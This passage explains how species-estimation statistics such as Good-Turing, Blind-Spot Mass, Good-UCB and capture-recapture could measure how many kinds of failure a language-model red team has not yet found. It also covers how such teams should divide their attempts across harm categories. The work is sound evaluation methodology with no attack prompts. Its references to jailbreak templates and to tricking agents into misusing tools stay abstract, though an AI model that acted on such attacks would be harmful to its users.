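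### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers had a similar problem. A *fuzzer* is a program that tries to crash other software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. If the fuzzer runs for a day without causing a crash, its user has to decide whether to continue. *STADS* ("Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species"; Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a caught animal and the path that input takes through the code as the animal's species.

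He ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that browsers use to read images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

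A new crash must be on a new path, so the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a new crash. For crashes alone, the rule of three would give a tighter upper limit, about 1 in 42 million. Good-Turing has the advantage of showing whether the search is still finding anything new. At 12 hours it clearly was, so stopping then would have been premature even though there had been no crashes. A red team could do the same by sorting all of a model's replies into kinds, including the harmless ones, so that it has something to count before the first break.

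Böhme tested the estimators on six programs and found that they became more accurate with more inputs, even though AFL adapts its search to what it has found. But this adaptation could still make a forecast too low. Ten minutes into one run, AFL had reached 70.5% of the program's statements and was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes later. It reached 83.3%, because it had found a productive new direction.

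The results also hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that a bug's frequency in fuzzing reflects the fuzzer's random choices, not how people use the software. The paper applies the same formula to reports from beta testers, where it estimates the share of users who will meet a bug that testing missed. Similarly, the red team's 3.6% applies to that team's next break, and ordinary users might encounter unlisted failures much more or less often.

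Their method needs a record of every encounter, including repeats. Many companies keep only one entry per bug, so every kind appears once and the formula gives 100%. A red team that discards duplicate findings would have the same problem. The "upper bound" in their title also holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% against a true value of 27.7%, but it fell below the true value in 47% of samples.

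### Blind-Spot Mass and kinds seen only a few times

A kind of failure seen once or twice is no longer unknown, but testers still know little about it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the missing mass to cover such cases. Their measure is

B(τ) = total probability of all the states observed fewer than τ times,

where a state is a kind of situation that a machine-learning system may face. With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. They also propose a version that multiplies each state's probability by a severity weight.

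The data came from wearable motion sensors and from 275 hospital admissions, grouped by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. With τ = 5, the blind-spot mass was 94.9% in both datasets. A model that was perfect in the well-observed states and right half the time in the others would have an overall accuracy of about 53%.

The blind-spot mass depends on how finely the data are sorted, so Pal and colleagues conclude too much when they take the matching figures as evidence that machine learning generally covers most real-world situations poorly. In one set of sensor recordings, they first used 14 activities as the states, then added the sensor's tilt to make 44, then the intensity of movement to make 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time on the same recordings. The 94.9% for the sensors came from a still finer division. With 275 admissions, no more than 55 diagnosis codes could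 have reached five cases each.

The published figures also aren't Good-Turing estimates, despite the paper's subtitle. They are sums of each state's share of the sample, which gives an unseen state a probability of zero. A red team can correct this by using the Good-Turing version of B(5), which is the share of observations in kinds seen *up to* five times, instead of fewer than five. Suppose that, of the 60 kinds of break, 18 appeared once, 10 twice, 6 three times, 4 four times and 3 five times. These make up 87 of the 500 breaks, so B(5) is 17.4%. The red team would then expect about one break in six to be of a kind it has seen fewer than five times, including never.

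None of these experiments involved language models. The threshold is the most useful addition for red teaming, because a developer usually needs several examples of a failure before it can fix its cause or measure its rate.

### Sending the next attempt where something new is likely

The missing mass can also guide the budget. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, started from electricity grids, where operators have minutes to find the rare combinations of faults that could cause a collapse. They can draw candidates from several sources and want to find as many different dangerous ones as possible. The rule, called Good-UCB, gives each source the score

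(dangerous items seen exactly once / requests to this source) + C × √(ln 4t / requests to this source),

where t is the number of the current request and C sets the size of the bonus, as in UCB. An item counts only if it has appeared once across all the sources. The next request goes to the source with the highest score.

A red team can treat each harm category as a source and each kind of break as an item. The invented example below uses C = 0.1 after 1,000 attempts.

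| Harm | Attempts | Breaks | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance of a new kind | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 550 | 110 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Fraud | 400 | 20 | 12 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| Weapons | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Good-UCB chooses fraud over insults, because nearly all the insults repeat known kinds. A bandit that favoured past success would choose insults, which break the model 20% of the time. If the next two fraud attempts repeat two of the 12 kinds seen only once, fraud's score falls to 3.9% and the rule moves on to weapons, even though weapons have produced no breaks.

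The choice of C strongly affects how the rule divides attempts. The proofs use a value of about 4.2, which would raise the bonus for weapons to 170% and make the rule spread attempts almost evenly for a long time. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the rule finds nearly as many items as an ideal strategy would. Neglecting a source by mistake is also partly recoverable, because its undiscovered items are still there to find later.

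The proofs assume that the sources don't overlap, but one jailbreak template can break several harm categories. If reviewers sort breaks by technique, the same kind then appears in several sources, and the rule of always choosing the source most likely to yield something new is no longer optimal. Suppose one source always returns item A, and each of two others returns A 40% of the time, an item of its own 40% of the time and nothing otherwise. With two requests, the rule starts with the first source and finds 1.4 items on average, while using the other two finds 1.44. The difference is small, and the rule performed well in experiments with overlapping sources.

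Good-UCB counts every new kind of failure equally, so a red team that cares mostly about grave harms would have to count only severe kinds. The team could also add a source with no assigned harm, in which testers try whatever they like, so that the rule isn't limited to the listed categories.

### No known use in red teaming

No published study appears to have applied Good-Turing, Chao's formula or Good-UCB to the breaks found by red teaming a language model. Some work comes close. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* rewards coverage and novelty, but its metrics measure only what the search has found. *CoFiBreak* (2026), a paper on varied jailbreaks, cites a guide to comparing species richness in ecology.

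*Capture-recapture* estimates how many kinds of failure exist by comparing the findings of separate searches. If one team finds 30 kinds, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. The teams have found 38 between them, so about 12 remain unfound. The method's closest use to red teaming is in security audits that language models carry out on web applications. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that uses it to estimate how complete such audits are.

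Theodoro used capture-recapture to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from every log. In a live test, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. But in a simulation where logs lost records 20% more often for actions that another record couldn't show, the interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so nothing in the output revealed the problem. A red team using such methods would therefore have to check their assumptions separately.

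### Copying, new tactics and prizes

Those assumptions are hard to meet when people attack a model. Suppose one tester posts six of the 18 one-off breaks in a chat room, and colleagues repeat each one once. The estimate falls from 3.6% (18/500) to 2.4% (12/506), although nobody has explored anything new. Copying also distorts capture-recapture. If the second team had borrowed six findings from the first, so that 18 of its 20 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 33 instead of 50.

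One remedy is to count testers instead of breaks. Eriksson notes that butterflies of one species tend to turn up together, so treating each day's catch as independent is more reasonable than treating each butterfly as independent. A red team could likewise record which kinds of failure each tester found and look for those that only one tester found. This accounts for testers repeating themselves but not for testers copying each other. It also leaves far fewer observations, especially when a few testers make most of the attacks, as in Anthropic's 2022 study.

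The estimate assumes a fixed distribution, and that assumption fails when attackers change tactics. Tava's attackers wrote 110,592 attacks while their methods narrowed during training, so a team that pooled them all would be mixing the output of many different attackers. As an attacker's methods narrow, it produces fewer new kinds of failure, and the estimate falls even if the target has as many undiscovered weaknesses as before. The opposite happens when someone invents a technique that exposes many kinds of failure at once. Eriksson gives an extreme example in which all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either none of them or all of them. No formula can predict the size of such a discovery from earlier findings.

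Prizes influence what testers look for. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), a study of software flaws at one organisation, notes that bug bounties, hired penetration testers and in-house engineers each tend to find certain classes of flaw. If a contest pays only for tricking agents into misusing tools, its missing mass will mostly concern new ways of doing that. A low estimate would be almost no evidence about undiscovered failures involving self-harm or fraud.

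### How finely to sort the failures

Even with independent testers and no prizes, the estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If the reviewers sorted the 500 breaks into Llama Guard's fourteen categories, every category might appear at least twice, and the estimate would be zero. If they counted each wording as its own kind, nearly all the breaks would be unique, and the estimate would be close to 100%.

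There is no single correct way to divide failures into kinds. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* lists 2,521 distinct attack names from the research literature, but its taxonomy has 507 types, of which 401 appear in the papers it examined. It describes its categories as design choices and warns that another scheme would give different coverage figures. A red team could count two breaks as the same kind if the same fix would stop both. It should settle the scheme before counting and also report the estimate for a coarser and a finer version.

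Sorting mistakes also matter more than usual. A false alarm from the judge often resembles nothing else in the data, so it gets counted as a separate kind of failure. If 5 of the 18 one-off breaks were false alarms, the corrected estimate would be 13/495, or 2.6%. Having people read all 18 replies is probably the easiest way to improve the estimate.

### When a red team finds nothing

If the team finds no breaks, the formula for breaks becomes 0/0. Dividing by attempts instead gives zero, however few attempts the team made, so that zero doesn't show that the risk is low. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) support this warning in the *International AI Safety Report*, citing a 2023 study of tools for red teaming neural networks as evidence that bugs often escape detection.

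According to Bengio and colleagues, the results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions it gets, how many rounds of attack it makes and which tools the model can use. These choices affect which risks a team can find, and Good-Turing can't correct for them because it uses only what that team found. A second team with different backgrounds and instructions would test the estimate directly. If the first team's 3.6% also applied to the second, about 7 of the second team's first 200 breaks would be of kinds the first team never saw. Finding 40 such breaks instead would mean that the 3.6% reflected the first team's habits more than the model's remaining failures.
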